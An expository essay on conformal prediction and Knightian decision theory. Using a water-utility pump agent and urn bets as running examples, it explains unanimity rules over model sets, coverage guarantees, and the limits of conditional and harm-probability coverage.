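# Conformal prediction sets as model sets with distribution-free coverage guarantees

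## An agent that acts only when every plausible model agrees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a single forecast into a set of possible outcomes. The user chooses in advance how often the set may miss the true outcome, say one time in twenty, and data from past cases determine how large the set must be. Researchers mostly use it to attach error rates to the predictions of machine-learning systems. It also bears on an older question in decision theory, the study of rational choice. A cautious agent can follow the rule of leaving its present course only when every plausible account of the world favours leaving, but someone has to decide how many accounts are plausible.

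Suppose a water utility has put a software agent in charge of its pumps. The agent can keep the normal pump setting, which is the status quo, or raise it. Raising it is better unless the peak pressure passes 10 bar, in which case a pipe bursts. The agent doesn't know what the peak will be or how probable a high peak is. The utility's engineers could write down several models of how pressure responds to the pumps, all compatible with the records, and bursts would be rare under some and common under others. When should the agent raise the setting?

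### Bewley's rule

The textbook approach needs one probability distribution. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds these up to get the action's expected utility, then takes the action with the highest. This ranks every pair of actions, a property economists call completeness. Truman Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986) replaced completeness with an assumption of inertia, under which the agent leaves a status quo option only for an alternative it prefers. (The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not.) The hard part was making inertia precise and defending it as rational, and the journal version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), contains three formulations.

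What "prefers" means here needs a set of probability distributions instead of one. Call a description of how outcomes arise a model: given the situation and the action, it assigns a probability to each outcome. Let M be the model set, meaning all the models the agent treats as plausible. Write a₀ for the status quo, a for the alternative, and U(a, m) for the expected utility of a if model m is right. The unanimity rule is then:

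> Leave a₀ for a only if U(a, m) ≥ U(a₀, m) for every m in M.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, write Bewley's version with a strict inequality, so the alternative has to be better under every model. The difference matters only when some model makes the two options exactly equal. Either way, the decision depends only on the smallest advantage of the alternative over the status quo across all models in M.

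The unanimity rule compares the actions model by model, so it permits more departures from the status quo than it may seem to. Suppose the alternative has an expected utility of 3 under one model and 8 under another, while the status quo has 2 and 7. The alternative is better by one unit under both models, so the rule permits it. Echenique and colleagues study a stricter criterion, which requires the alternative's lowest expected utility to exceed the status quo's highest. Since 3 does not exceed 7, an agent using that criterion keeps the status quo. The better-known max-min rule picks the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. It ranks every pair of actions and gives the status quo no special standing.

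*Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper (2000), presents inertia as caution, since someone who cannot tell whether a change would leave them better off has little reason to change. Inertia also keeps an agent with incomplete preferences from making a series of contradictory choices. But when several alternatives all beat the status quo under every model, the agent needs another rule to choose among them.

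### How one model can block an action

*Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) gives the example of an urn that holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. The decision maker has seen fifteen draws with replacement, nine of them black. A bet on the next draw wins 15 dollars if the ball is black and loses 10 if it is white. The status quo is not betting, which is worth 0. If the share of black balls is p, the bet has an expected value of 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10 dollars, so it beats not betting exactly when p is above 0.4.

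The next example uses a set of three models. The last column of the table compares the probability of the fifteen observed draws under each model with their probability under the best-fitting model.

| Model: share of black balls | Utility of not betting | Expected utility of betting | Fit to the draws, relative to the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.5 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0 | −5 | 0.003 |

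The bet has a positive advantage under two models, including the one that fits best. The agent still does not bet, because the advantage under the 20% model is −5, the smallest in the table. This single-model veto holds even though the observed draws are about 300 times less probable under the 20% model than under the 60% model. The unanimity rule does not weigh the models against one another, so adding a thousand more models that support the bet would make no difference. Enlarging M can only block actions. An agent with one model in M is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, while an agent with every share from 0 to 100% in M would refuse any bet it could lose.

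The water utility has the same problem. If the raised setting usually leads to a burst pipe under even one model in the set, the utility keeps the pumps at normal, however poorly that model fits the records.

Still, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) make a serious argument for a veto in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote gives no protection if that member is in the minority. Using the highest probability of harm that any member predicts does give protection, because it cannot be lower than the correct member's prediction. The reasoning is sound, but it requires the correct member to be on the committee, and the surest way to achieve that is to include a great many people, including some with unreasonable theories.

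### How large the set should be

The agent could bet if it dropped the 20% model, but it needs a reason to drop it. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) call where to draw the line between plausible and implausible models a major question. They draw it using each model's fit relative to the best model, which is shown in the table's last column. A model stays in the set if its relative fit reaches a threshold that the designer picks.

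In the urn case, the bet breaks even if 40% of the balls are black, and the model with that share has a relative fit of 8/27, or about 0.30. Given the same draws and the same bet, the agent bets if its designer sets the threshold at 0.35 and declines if the designer sets it at 0.25.

A high threshold makes an agent more decisive but no safer, because it can exclude the true model. Löhr and colleagues illustrate this with ten draws from a process that succeeds half the time, where the best-fitting model puts the success rate at 0.6. The relative fit of the true rate is about 0.82, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. Agreement among the remaining models then gives very little assurance that an action is good. If the urn had contained 30% black balls, an agent that considered only the 60% and 50% models would have bet, since both models favored it, and lost an average of $2.50 per bet.

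Insurers face this problem on a larger scale when they price hurricane cover from collections of models that disagree, as Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) describe in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*. Risk Management Solutions, a leading modelling firm, uses 13 models, and an assessment for a Florida state commission used 972. Some of the 13 are incompatible. In one group, the quiet Atlantic of the 1970s and 1980s is a phase that will return, while in another it was the result of volcanic aerosols and is not expected to return. Historical records can rule out few of the models because they offer at most 120 years of usable data on hurricane frequency, while the British regulator requires that insurers fail no more than once in 200 years. Under many cautious decision rules, a large set of models would stop insurers from selling much of the hurricane cover they sell today,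 but a small set may leave out uncertainty that matters to them. In practice, firms average the models, and uneasy insurers then multiply the resulting probabilities by a factor above one, which managers choose ad hoc.

Bengio and colleagues produced both failures in a simulation. An agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 rounds, and if a reward exceeded a set level, the device exploded and the episode ended. A guardrail blocked any action whose probability of causing an explosion was too high under even one theory in the plausible set. A theory stayed in the set if its share of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it was at least a given cut-off. Over 10,000 episodes, a high cut-off gave a small set, so the guardrail blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. When the cut-off was near zero, the set was so large that the guardrail blocked almost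 every action, which kept both explosions and rewards low.

A theorem in the same paper connects the cut-off to an error rate. The true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the cut-off is below δ times the probability the agent initially gave the true theory. The simulation had 1,024 equally probable candidates, so a 95% guarantee requires a cut-off below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At cut-offs that low, the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Outside a simulation, nobody knows how much initial probability the true theory had, or whether it had any. The paper lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

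Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, let the designer choose the size of the model set. Their agent ranks its world-models by probability and takes them from the top until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95%, then applies the max-min rule to that set. The 95% is a share of the agent's own belief, which depends on its prior probabilities, so it does not mean that such sets contain the truth in 95 cases out of 100.

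Hill thinks the size of the model set should depend on what is at stake. If the urn bet is multiplied by 100,000, it wins 1.5 million dollars or loses a million. An agent with a fixed model set must make the same decision as before, because scaling the payoffs doesn't change the sign of the expected payoff under any model. Yet it seems reasonable to take the small bet after fifteen draws and hesitate over the large one. Hill therefore has the agent demand more confidence in its beliefs as the stakes rise, which means consulting a larger set. This seems right, but it gives only the direction of the change, and the decision maker still has to choose how large a set to use when a million dollars is at stake.

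Hill's discussion of the urn also offers another way to fix the size of the set. If 40% of the balls were black, nine or more of fifteen draws would be black a little under 10% of the time. A statistical test at the 10% level therefore rules out a 40% share and everything below it, and the small bet is favourable under every share that remains. At the stricter 5% level, the 40% share and some slightly lower ones remain, so the bet is no longer favourable under every model in the set. The size of the set now depends on the error rate the designer is willing to accept. Bewley (1988), in *Knightian Decision Theory and Econometric Inference*, had already noted the similarity between such tests and choice with many priors, and asked how much aversion to uncertainty the customary 5% level implies. The urn test, though, requires knowing that the draws are independent and that the share of black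 balls never changes. We rarely know this much about real systems, including the utility's pipes.

### Models, outcomes and parameters

In the literature, sets with a known error rate contain one of three kinds of object, which are easy to confuse.

| Object | Definition | At the water utility | A set of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What happens in one case | The peak pressure on a given day | Prediction set: the pressures that may occur that day |
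| Model | The probability of each outcome, given the situation and the action | An account of how probable each peak is at each pump setting | Model set: the accounts the agent treats as plausible |
| Parameter | A number, or several, that picks one model out of a family | How strongly pressure responds to the pumps, when the family fixes everything else | Parameter set, for instance a confidence interval |

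For a given situation and action, each model in M yields a probability distribution over outcomes. Löhr and colleagues, among others, call the set of these distributions a credal set. Authors usually require a credal set to be convex, so that any average of two members is also a member. This requirement doesn't change what the unanimity rule decides, because if two models both favour the alternative, so does every average of them.

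A range of parameter values defines a set of models only if we assume a model family. For the urn, the parameter is the share of black balls, and the family is independent draws from an unchanging urn. If somebody is swapping the balls between draws, no value of the parameter is right. Simeone (2026) points out in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that the choice of a family biases any decision maker who relies on it.

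Covering the outcome does not guarantee covering the true model. A set containing both "black" and "white" always includes the next ball's colour but gives no information about the share of black balls. Conversely, someone who knew the exact share would still not know the next colour. For the pumps, a range of pressures can likewise contain the day's true peak even if every model the engineers have written down is wrong.

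Conformal prediction gives the agent a set whose size depends on a chosen miss rate instead of a designer's judgment about what is plausible. The guarantee, called coverage, is that the set misses the actual outcome with probability no higher than that rate. It doesn't require a correct model of the system, only that past and new cases be exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information.

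## How conformal prediction gives a set guaranteed coverage

The guarantee comes from one condition on the data and a short argument about ranks. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the method's earliest forms to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. Harris Papadopoulos and others in the same circle introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people use today, in a 2002 paper.

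### Exchangeability

Take a list of random quantities Z₁, …, Zₘ, such as the errors in the water utility's pressure forecasts on m different days. The list is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint distribution:

> For every permutation σ of 1, …, m, the lists (Z₁, …, Zₘ) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(m)) have the same joint distribution.

Over two days, this means a small error followed by a large one is exactly as probable as the reverse.

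Statisticians more often assume that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every case comes from the same distribution and no case carries information about another. Such data are always exchangeable, because the probability of the whole list is the product of the individual probabilities, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, since exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution but can depend on one another.

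Draws from an urn without replacement are exchangeable but not independent. Suppose the urn holds six black balls and four white ones. The probability of drawing black then white, 6/10 × 4/9, equals the probability of drawing white then black, 4/10 × 6/9. The draws are not independent because a black ball on the first draw lowers the chance of black on the second from 6/10 to 5/9.

Data that an agent collects for itself may be neither independent nor exchangeable. Suppose forecast errors are mostly small at the normal pump setting and mostly large at the raised one. The agent starts at normal and raises the setting after any day with a small error. A small error followed by a large one is then common, while the reverse order is rare, so the errors are not exchangeable. They are not independent either, because the first error determines the setting for the second. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues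 (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, give active learning as a real case, in which a machine-learning system uses its past results to choose what data to collect next. They call exchangeability a very strong assumption and warn against reading "distribution-free" as "robust to a change of distribution". The guarantee holds for any distribution, provided that all the cases share it.

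A theorem of Bruno de Finetti connects exchangeability to the models of the previous section. It shows that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first picked a model at random and then drawn every case independently from it. Conformal prediction works without identifying that model.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction uses some past cases to train a predictor and the rest for calibration. Here, x is the situation, including the action, y is the outcome, and α is the permitted miss rate.

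1. Train a predictor f on the first part. At the water utility, f(x) is a forecast of the day's peak pressure.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger the worse the outcome y fits the prediction for x. The simplest is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. Compute it for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Sort the n scores and find the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q. If k is larger than n, set q to infinity.
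4. For a new situation x, put into the prediction set every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With the absolute error as the score, the prediction set is the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

The n + 1 in the third step corrects for small samples. Suppose there are ten calibration cases and α is 0.1. The formula gives k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, which selects the largest of the ten errors, and a new case has a 10/11 chance, about 91%, of an error no larger than that. Using n instead would select the ninth smallest error. Nine of the ten calibration errors are no larger than that, but a new case has only a 9/11 chance, about 82%, of an error that small.

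The training and calibration data have to be separate because a predictor usually fits the cases it trained on better than new ones. If the training cases were also used for calibration, their errors would be too small, which would make the prediction set too small. A subtler mistake is to train two predictors and keep the one with the lower average error on the calibration cases. Each predictor has guaranteed coverage by itself, but the selected one doesn't, because the calibration data influenced the selection.

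The user can otherwise choose any score, and Angelopoulos and colleagues consider this the user's most important decision. Absolute error gives intervals of the same width in every situation. Dividing it by an estimate of the outcome's variability in situation x gives wider intervals where outcomes are harder to predict. For a predictor that assigns probabilities to a list of labels, the score can be minus the label's probability, and the set then contains all labels with probabilities above some threshold. A utility concerned only with high pressure could use the signed error y − f(x), which gives only an upper limit.

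### The rank argument

Suppose there are four past errors and one new one, all different. If the five are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the largest with probability 1/5. A set of all outcomes whose error would be no larger than the largest past error therefore contains the new outcome with probability 4/5.

The general proof has the same form. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores, and let Sₙ₊₁ be the score the new case will have once its true outcome is known. Assume first that no two scores are equal.

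By construction, the set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when fewer than k calibration scores are below Sₙ₊₁, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores.

Exchangeability enters here, and nowhere else. The predictor is already fixed, so the same function s turns every case into its score, and exchangeable cases give exchangeable scores. Each of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list is then equally likely for Sₙ₊₁, with probability 1/(n + 1). Hence

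> P(the set contains the true outcome) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because rounding up makes k at least (n + 1)(1 − α).

Ties between scores can only raise the coverage probability, so the lower bound still holds. Without ties, there is also an upper bound. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is only slightly above the target when n is large. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the bounds are 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90/100.

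The proof requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, and no calculation on the old cases alone can establish that. It uses no prior probability for the true model, which the theorem of Bengio and colleagues required, and no family of models, which the urn test required. The inequality holds exactly for any n, so the sample need not be large.

### Full conformal prediction

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for training the predictor, because some are set aside for calibration. The original method, now known as full conformal prediction, uses every case for both training and calibration. For each candidate outcome y, the user adds the new situation to the data with y as its outcome, retrains the predictor on all n + 1 cases, and scores all of them. The set includes y if the new case's score is among the k smallest.

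When the candidate is the true outcome, the enlarged data set consists of n + 1 real cases. If the training procedure ignores the order of the cases, it treats them all alike, and the rank argument applies as before. The results for false candidates affect the size of the set but not its coverage.

Full conformal prediction takes much more computing than split conformal prediction, which trains one predictor and reuses it. To produce one interval for a pressure between 5 and 12 bar, in steps of 0.1 bar, the utility would have to train 71 predictors. Shortcuts exist for some simple predictors, such as linear regression, but full conformal prediction is rarely practical for a large neural network.

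### The pump agent's decision

Suppose the utility has forecast errors from 99 calibration days. On 90 of those days the pumps were at the normal setting, and the largest error was 0.8 bar, the 90th smallest of the 99. On the other nine days the pumps were at the raised setting, and the errors ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 bar, with the 98th smallest of all 99 at 1.3 bar. Today the predictor forecasts a peak of 9.0 bar if the agent raises the setting. The agent raises it only if no pressure in the prediction set is above the 10 bar limit.

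| Permitted miss rate α | k | k-th smallest error | Prediction set | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.8 bar | 8.2 to 9.8 bar | Raise |
| 0.02 | 98 | 1.3 bar | 7.7 to 10.3 bar | Keep normal |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.4 bar | 7.6 to 10.4 bar | Keep normal |
| 0.005 | 100 | None | Every pressure | Keep normal |

All four rows use the same forecast and data and differ only in the miss rate, α, which the utility still has to choose. Unlike a threshold for relative fit, α is a frequency of error that engineers can debate and later check against the records.

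The 90% in the first row is an average over both kinds of day, and a margin of 0.8 bar would have missed the peak on all nine raised days. The calculation also assumes that today arose in the same way as the 99 past days, which may be false once the agent picks the settings.

The prediction set can also be read as the result of a series of tests, one for each candidate outcome. A candidate's p-value is the number of past scores at least as large as its own, plus one, divided by n + 1. Under exchangeability, this is the probability of a rank at least this extreme. The set contains the outcomes with a p-value above α. For example, a peak of 9.9 bar would mean an error of 0.9. Nine past errors are at least that large, so the p-value is 10/100, which is not above α = 0.1, and the set excludes 9.9 bar. Hill's urn test did the same for models, but here the tests are applied to outcomes, and the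 only hypothesis is that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones.

### Rare catastrophes

The prediction set in the table's last row is useless. At α = 0.005, k is ⌈100 × 0.995⌉ = 100, but there are only 99 errors, so the set has to include every pressure. The agent can then never raise the setting, however good the forecasts are.

For a finite threshold, k can be at most n, which requires

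> n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A miss rate of 0.005 requires 199 calibration cases, and a rate of one in a million requires 999,999. At one case a day, collecting that many would take the utility more than 2,700 years, during which the pipes, pumps and city would have to stay the same.

This limit follows from the rank argument. A new score exceeds all n past scores with probability 1/(n + 1), and the past scores don't bound how far it exceeds them. Guaranteeing a smaller miss rate from the same data requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution beyond the largest observed error, for example that errors follow a bell curve. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, and such assumptions are hardest to check for extreme errors.

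The hurricane insurers have the same difficulty. Their regulator's standard of one failure in 200 years corresponds to α = 0.005, so with one case per year they would need 199 years of records. They have at most 120, so the lowest miss rate their records can support is 1/121, or about 0.8%. Even that rate assumes all 120 years are exchangeable, which is false under some of their models.

The calibration cases need not include a catastrophe. A million uneventful cases are enough if the largest error among them would still leave the new forecast on the safe side of the limit. A computer service that handles a million similar requests a day could collect them in one day. But for slow systems and one-off decisions, conformal prediction can't certify the very small failure rates that people usually want for catastrophes.

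### Coverage after calibration

The probability in the guarantee averages over both the new case and the calibration sample. But the utility calibrates once and reuses the same threshold every day. If its 99 calibration days happened to be unusually easy to forecast, the threshold is too low and the sets will miss too often for as long as the utility uses that threshold. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes the resulting coverage as varying across calibration samples but fixed once calibration is complete.

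For i.i.d. cases with continuous scores, the exact distribution of this coverage is known. Replace each score by its percentile in the true distribution of scores. The percentiles are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 whatever the original distribution was, and the coverage of the set is the percentile of the k-th smallest calibration score. The k-th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta distribution, a standard family of bell-like or skewed curves on the interval from 0 to 1:

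> Coverage given the calibration sample ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) credit this result to Vovk in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. The mean coverage is k/(n + 1), the same value as in the rank argument.

For the pumps at α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. Roughly two-thirds of calibration samples give coverage between 0.87 and 0.93, and about 6% give less than 0.85. Low coverage is more likely with smaller samples. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 calibration cases and the same target, coverage falls below 0.85 about 15% of the time and below 0.80 about 4% of the time. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, coverage with 1,000 cases typically lies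 between 0.88 and 0.92, which they consider sufficient for most purposes.

The long-run result does not require independence. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves from exchangeability alone that the fraction of future cases covered converges, as their number grows, to a value with the same Beta distribution.

The spread in miss rates across calibration samples matters more when α is small, because fewer past cases then determine the threshold. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, only about 0.3% of samples lead to a miss rate more than double the permitted one. At α = 0.02, about 9% do. The figure is about 14% with 199 cases, the minimum for α = 0.005, and also with 999,999 cases and a permitted miss rate of one in a million.

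A utility that wants to reduce this risk can calibrate more strictly. If it uses the 95th smallest of its 99 errors instead of the 90th, coverage will fall below 90% for only about 2.5% of calibration samples. For small miss rates, stricter calibration requires more data. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is no higher than 0.005, the utility needs 598 i.i.d. cases, about three times the minimum. For a miss rate of one in a million, it needs about three million cases.

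This remedy applies only to split conformal prediction. For full conformal prediction, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, for large samples, a fraction of data sets close to α produces prediction sets that miss every future outcome. The average coverage is still at least 1 − α, since nearly all the misses fall on those data sets. Nobody would choose this artificial score in practice, but its existence rules out a general guarantee.

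### Bad predictors

The rank argument does not require the forecasts to be accurate. Suppose the utility's predictor were worse and every calibration error were three times as large. The 90th smallest error would be 2.4 bar instead of 0.8, so the set around the same forecast of 9.0 bar would run from 6.6 to 11.4 bar. It would still have 90% coverage, but the agent would now keep the normal setting.

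With a bad predictor, the utility therefore loses opportunities to act, but its average miss rate does not rise. The upper bound on coverage also limits excess width. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that intervals of constant width are no wider than needed to make up for the predictor's errors. An agent with a better predictor gets narrower sets at the same α and can act more often.

Coverage alone is thus a poor measure of a set's usefulness. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. The set is then a random selection of the possible outcomes, just large enough to contain the true one at the required rate. For the pumps at α = 0.1, the set would contain about nine-tenths of all possible pressures, scattered above and below 10 bar regardless of the forecast. The agent would therefore almost never raise the setting.

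## What cannot be covered without assumptions: the single case and the underlying model

The utility's 90% set covers all 90 days at the normal setting and none of the nine at the raised one. The agent consults the set only to decide whether to raise the pumps, so the days the set misses are the ones that matter to the agent. If the forecast is 9.0 bar and is too low by as much as on those nine days, the peak will be between 9.9 and 10.4 bar, and most of that range is above the limit.

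The guarantee holds on average over all cases, so high coverage on easy cases can make up for low coverage on hard ones. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

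### Coverage in a single situation

The guarantee that the young patient wants is conditional coverage, which holds the situation x fixed:

> P(the set contains the outcome, given that the new situation is x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution and almost every x.

"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. The coverage in the previous section also averages over situations and is called marginal coverage.

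If the situation can take only a few values, conditional coverage is easy to get, because the utility can calibrate separately for each value, using only the past cases that share it. Suppose days differ only in pump setting. There are nine raised days, the fewest that give a finite threshold at α = 0.1. The formula gives k = ⌈10 × 0.9⌉ = 9, so the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, 1.4 bar. The set around a forecast of 9.0 bar runs from 7.6 to 10.4 bar, so the agent keeps the normal setting, whereas under pooled calibration it chose the raised one.

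The peak depends on demand, temperature and the level in the tanks as well as the pump setting. These vary continuously, so no exact combination ever comes up twice. With continuous inputs like these, a method that has conditional coverage for every distribution can't give useful sets, because its set for any situation must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk and a 2014 paper by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

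For a chosen demand d and an absurd peak pressure, say 30 bar, the proof constructs a hypothetical world in which one day in a million has exactly these values and all other days are as they are in the real world. Demand on those other days never equals d exactly, so every day with demand d in the hypothetical world has a peak of 30 bar. To have 90% conditional coverage there, the method must include 30 bar in its set for d at least 90% of the time.

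The chance that 99 calibration days from the spiked world include a spike is below 0.0001, and without one they look just like days from the real world. A method that receives the same data returns the same set, so in the real world, too, its set for d contains 30 bar with probability of at least 0.8999. Making the spike rarer than one in a million brings this bound as close to 0.9 as we like. The same argument works for any other d and any other pressure.

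The expected width of such a set is infinite. A method that ignored the data and returned every pressure nine times out of ten, and the empty set the tenth time, would do just as well. The sets must be this wide even when the distribution is smooth, because a finite sample from a smooth distribution never rules out a spike, so no method can reliably detect smoothness and narrow its sets accordingly.

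### Coverage for groups of situations

A natural compromise is to guarantee coverage for groups of situations instead of single ones. Barber and colleagues studied the requirement that coverage be at least 1 − α in every group whose probability is at least δ, for instance 95% coverage in any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of all patients. A crude way to meet this requirement is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of αδ. Even if all the misses fell in one group of probability δ, the miss rate inside that group would be αδ/δ = α. This can make the sets very large. To guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of days, the utility needs an overall miss rate of 0.005, and with 99 calibration days that again means including every pressure.

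Barber and colleagues proved that no method does much better when the inputs are continuous. Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bar in every situation. Somebody who knew this could cover 90% of outcomes in each situation with an interval 3.3 bar wide. By their lower bound, a method that must guarantee the same coverage for every 5% group without knowing the distribution needs at least about 5.6 bar, the width the crude method would need if it knew the distribution. The interval has to be this wide because the data cannot rule out that the days with the largest errors form such a group, defined by some feature of demand and temperature. The method therefore has to cover those days too, although a useful interval would leave them out.

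What does work is naming the groups before looking at the calibration data. If the groups don't overlap, the utility can calibrate within each one, as it did for the two pump settings. Vovk and others developed this method in the early 2000s under the name Mondrian conformal prediction. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, extended the guarantee to groups that overlap, such as raised days and hot days. They start from the observation that conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α is the same as the condition

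> E[ f(x) × (c − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f of the situation,

where c is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it does not. Demanding this for every f is impossible, so they demand it for a class of functions that the user picks. If the class contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. With a function for each group, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, it is coverage in each group.

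Other functions protect against shifts. For example, f could be nonnegative and twice as large on hot days as on cool ones. If the condition holds for this f, coverage would stay at 1 − α even if hot days became twice as common relative to cool ones, provided that outcomes in a given situation behaved as before. One set can have this guarantee for every shift in a family, as long as a fixed, finite number of basic functions generates the family. For richer families, Gibbs and colleagues can only estimate how far coverage departs from the target under each shift.

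Their basic method may cover more than it needs to. In a group G, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

> 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

With two groups and 99 cases, if one day in eleven is a raised day, the last term is 0.22, so the upper limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative. With 999 cases the term falls to 0.022, so coverage among raised days must lie between 90% and 92.2%. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly the target coverage at any sample size.

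Coverage within groups is a real improvement for a cautious agent, and the groups should be the ones its decisions depend on. But each group needs its own data, so calibrating 20 groups at a miss rate of 0.005 takes at least 3,980 days, or nearly 11 years. Coverage within a group is also still an average. The set for days with raised pumps could miss on every hot day, unless someone had thought to group hot days separately beforehand. A separate problem is that grouping by pump setting doesn't guarantee coverage on the days when the agent raises the pumps because the set looked safe.

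### A set that covers the harm probability

The sets so far have contained outcomes, but the unanimity rule is applied to a set of models, and whether an action is favorable under a model depends on the probabilities in that model. Suppose the utility gains 1 unit from raising the setting if the pipes hold and loses 19 if one bursts. If the probability of a burst is π, raising has an expected advantage of (1 − π) − 19π = 1 − 20π, which is positive when π is below 5%. The agent needs a set of plausible values of π for today's situation, and under the unanimity rule it raises the setting only if none of them is above 5%.

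A set of outcomes is a poor substitute here. If bursts happen 20% of the time, a 90% prediction set will usually have to contain both "burst" and "no burst", even when its maker knows the true distribution perfectly. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, therefore asked whether a method could cover the probability itself. Write π(x) for the probability of the event in situation x, and C(x) for the interval of probabilities that the method returns. The requirement is:

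> P(C(x) contains π(x)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution.

Here x is a new, random situation, so this is only marginal coverage, the weaker kind that conformal prediction achieves for outcomes. Even this guarantee is too strong. Barber's theorem shows that, for every distribution without point masses (one where no exact situation has a positive probability of occurring), an interval that covers the event's probability must also cover its outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, with probability at least 1 − α. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer had published a closely related result in 2005.

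The theorem requires an interval for the probability π(x) to contain the next outcome, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time, which is a strange requirement. Suppose the event is a fair coin toss in every situation, so π(x) is always 0.5. After a million tosses, we would expect a narrow interval around 0.5. But the next toss can't be predicted, so the interval has to contain both 0 and 1 in at least 80% of cases to meet the requirement.

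### Coin tosses and fixed labels

The proof again compares two worlds. In the first, a fair coin decides each outcome. In the second, someone tossed the coin in advance for each of a million situations and listed the results. Each new case is a situation drawn at random from the list, with the outcome recorded there. The situation therefore determines the outcome in the second world, so π(x) is 0 for some situations and 1 for the others.

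The two worlds produce the same data unless a situation comes up twice. With 99 past cases and one new one, there are 4,950 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the probability of any repeat is below 0.005. A method with the required coverage must cover π(x) in the second world, where this is the same as covering the outcome. It must therefore also cover the outcome in the first world, with probability at least 0.9 − 0.005. Because the list is imaginary, we can make it long enough to bring the 0.005 as close to zero as we like, so the probability must be at least 0.9.

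For the pumps, pipes burst by chance in the first world. In the second, each exact combination of demand, temperature and tank level either always bursts a pipe or never does, and its outcome is unrelated to the outcomes of similar combinations. A distribution-free guarantee has to hold in the second world too, although no engineer believes in it, and no number of days without a repeated situation could rule it out.

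Barber also worked out how wide the intervals must be. If the event has the same probability t in every situation, with t at most one half, their expected length is at least

> 1 − α/(2t) when α is below t, and t/(2α) when α is at least t but below one half.

For t = 0.5 and α = 0.1 this gives 0.9, whatever the sample size. A method that ignored the data and returned the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten, and the empty set otherwise, would achieve the same average length. For rarer events the data are of some use. The bound is 0.75 at t = 0.2 and 0.25 at t = 0.05, though 0.25 is still five times the probability that the interval is meant to contain. Barber constructed a method whose interval lengths approach the bound as data accumulate, provided that some estimator can learn the true probabilities, so the bound is not loose.

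### What this does to the unanimity rule

An agent whose set of harm probabilities runs from near 0 to near 1 never leaves the status quo. The intervals are shorter when harm is rare, but Barber's argument can be adapted to show that the agent can still act only rarely.

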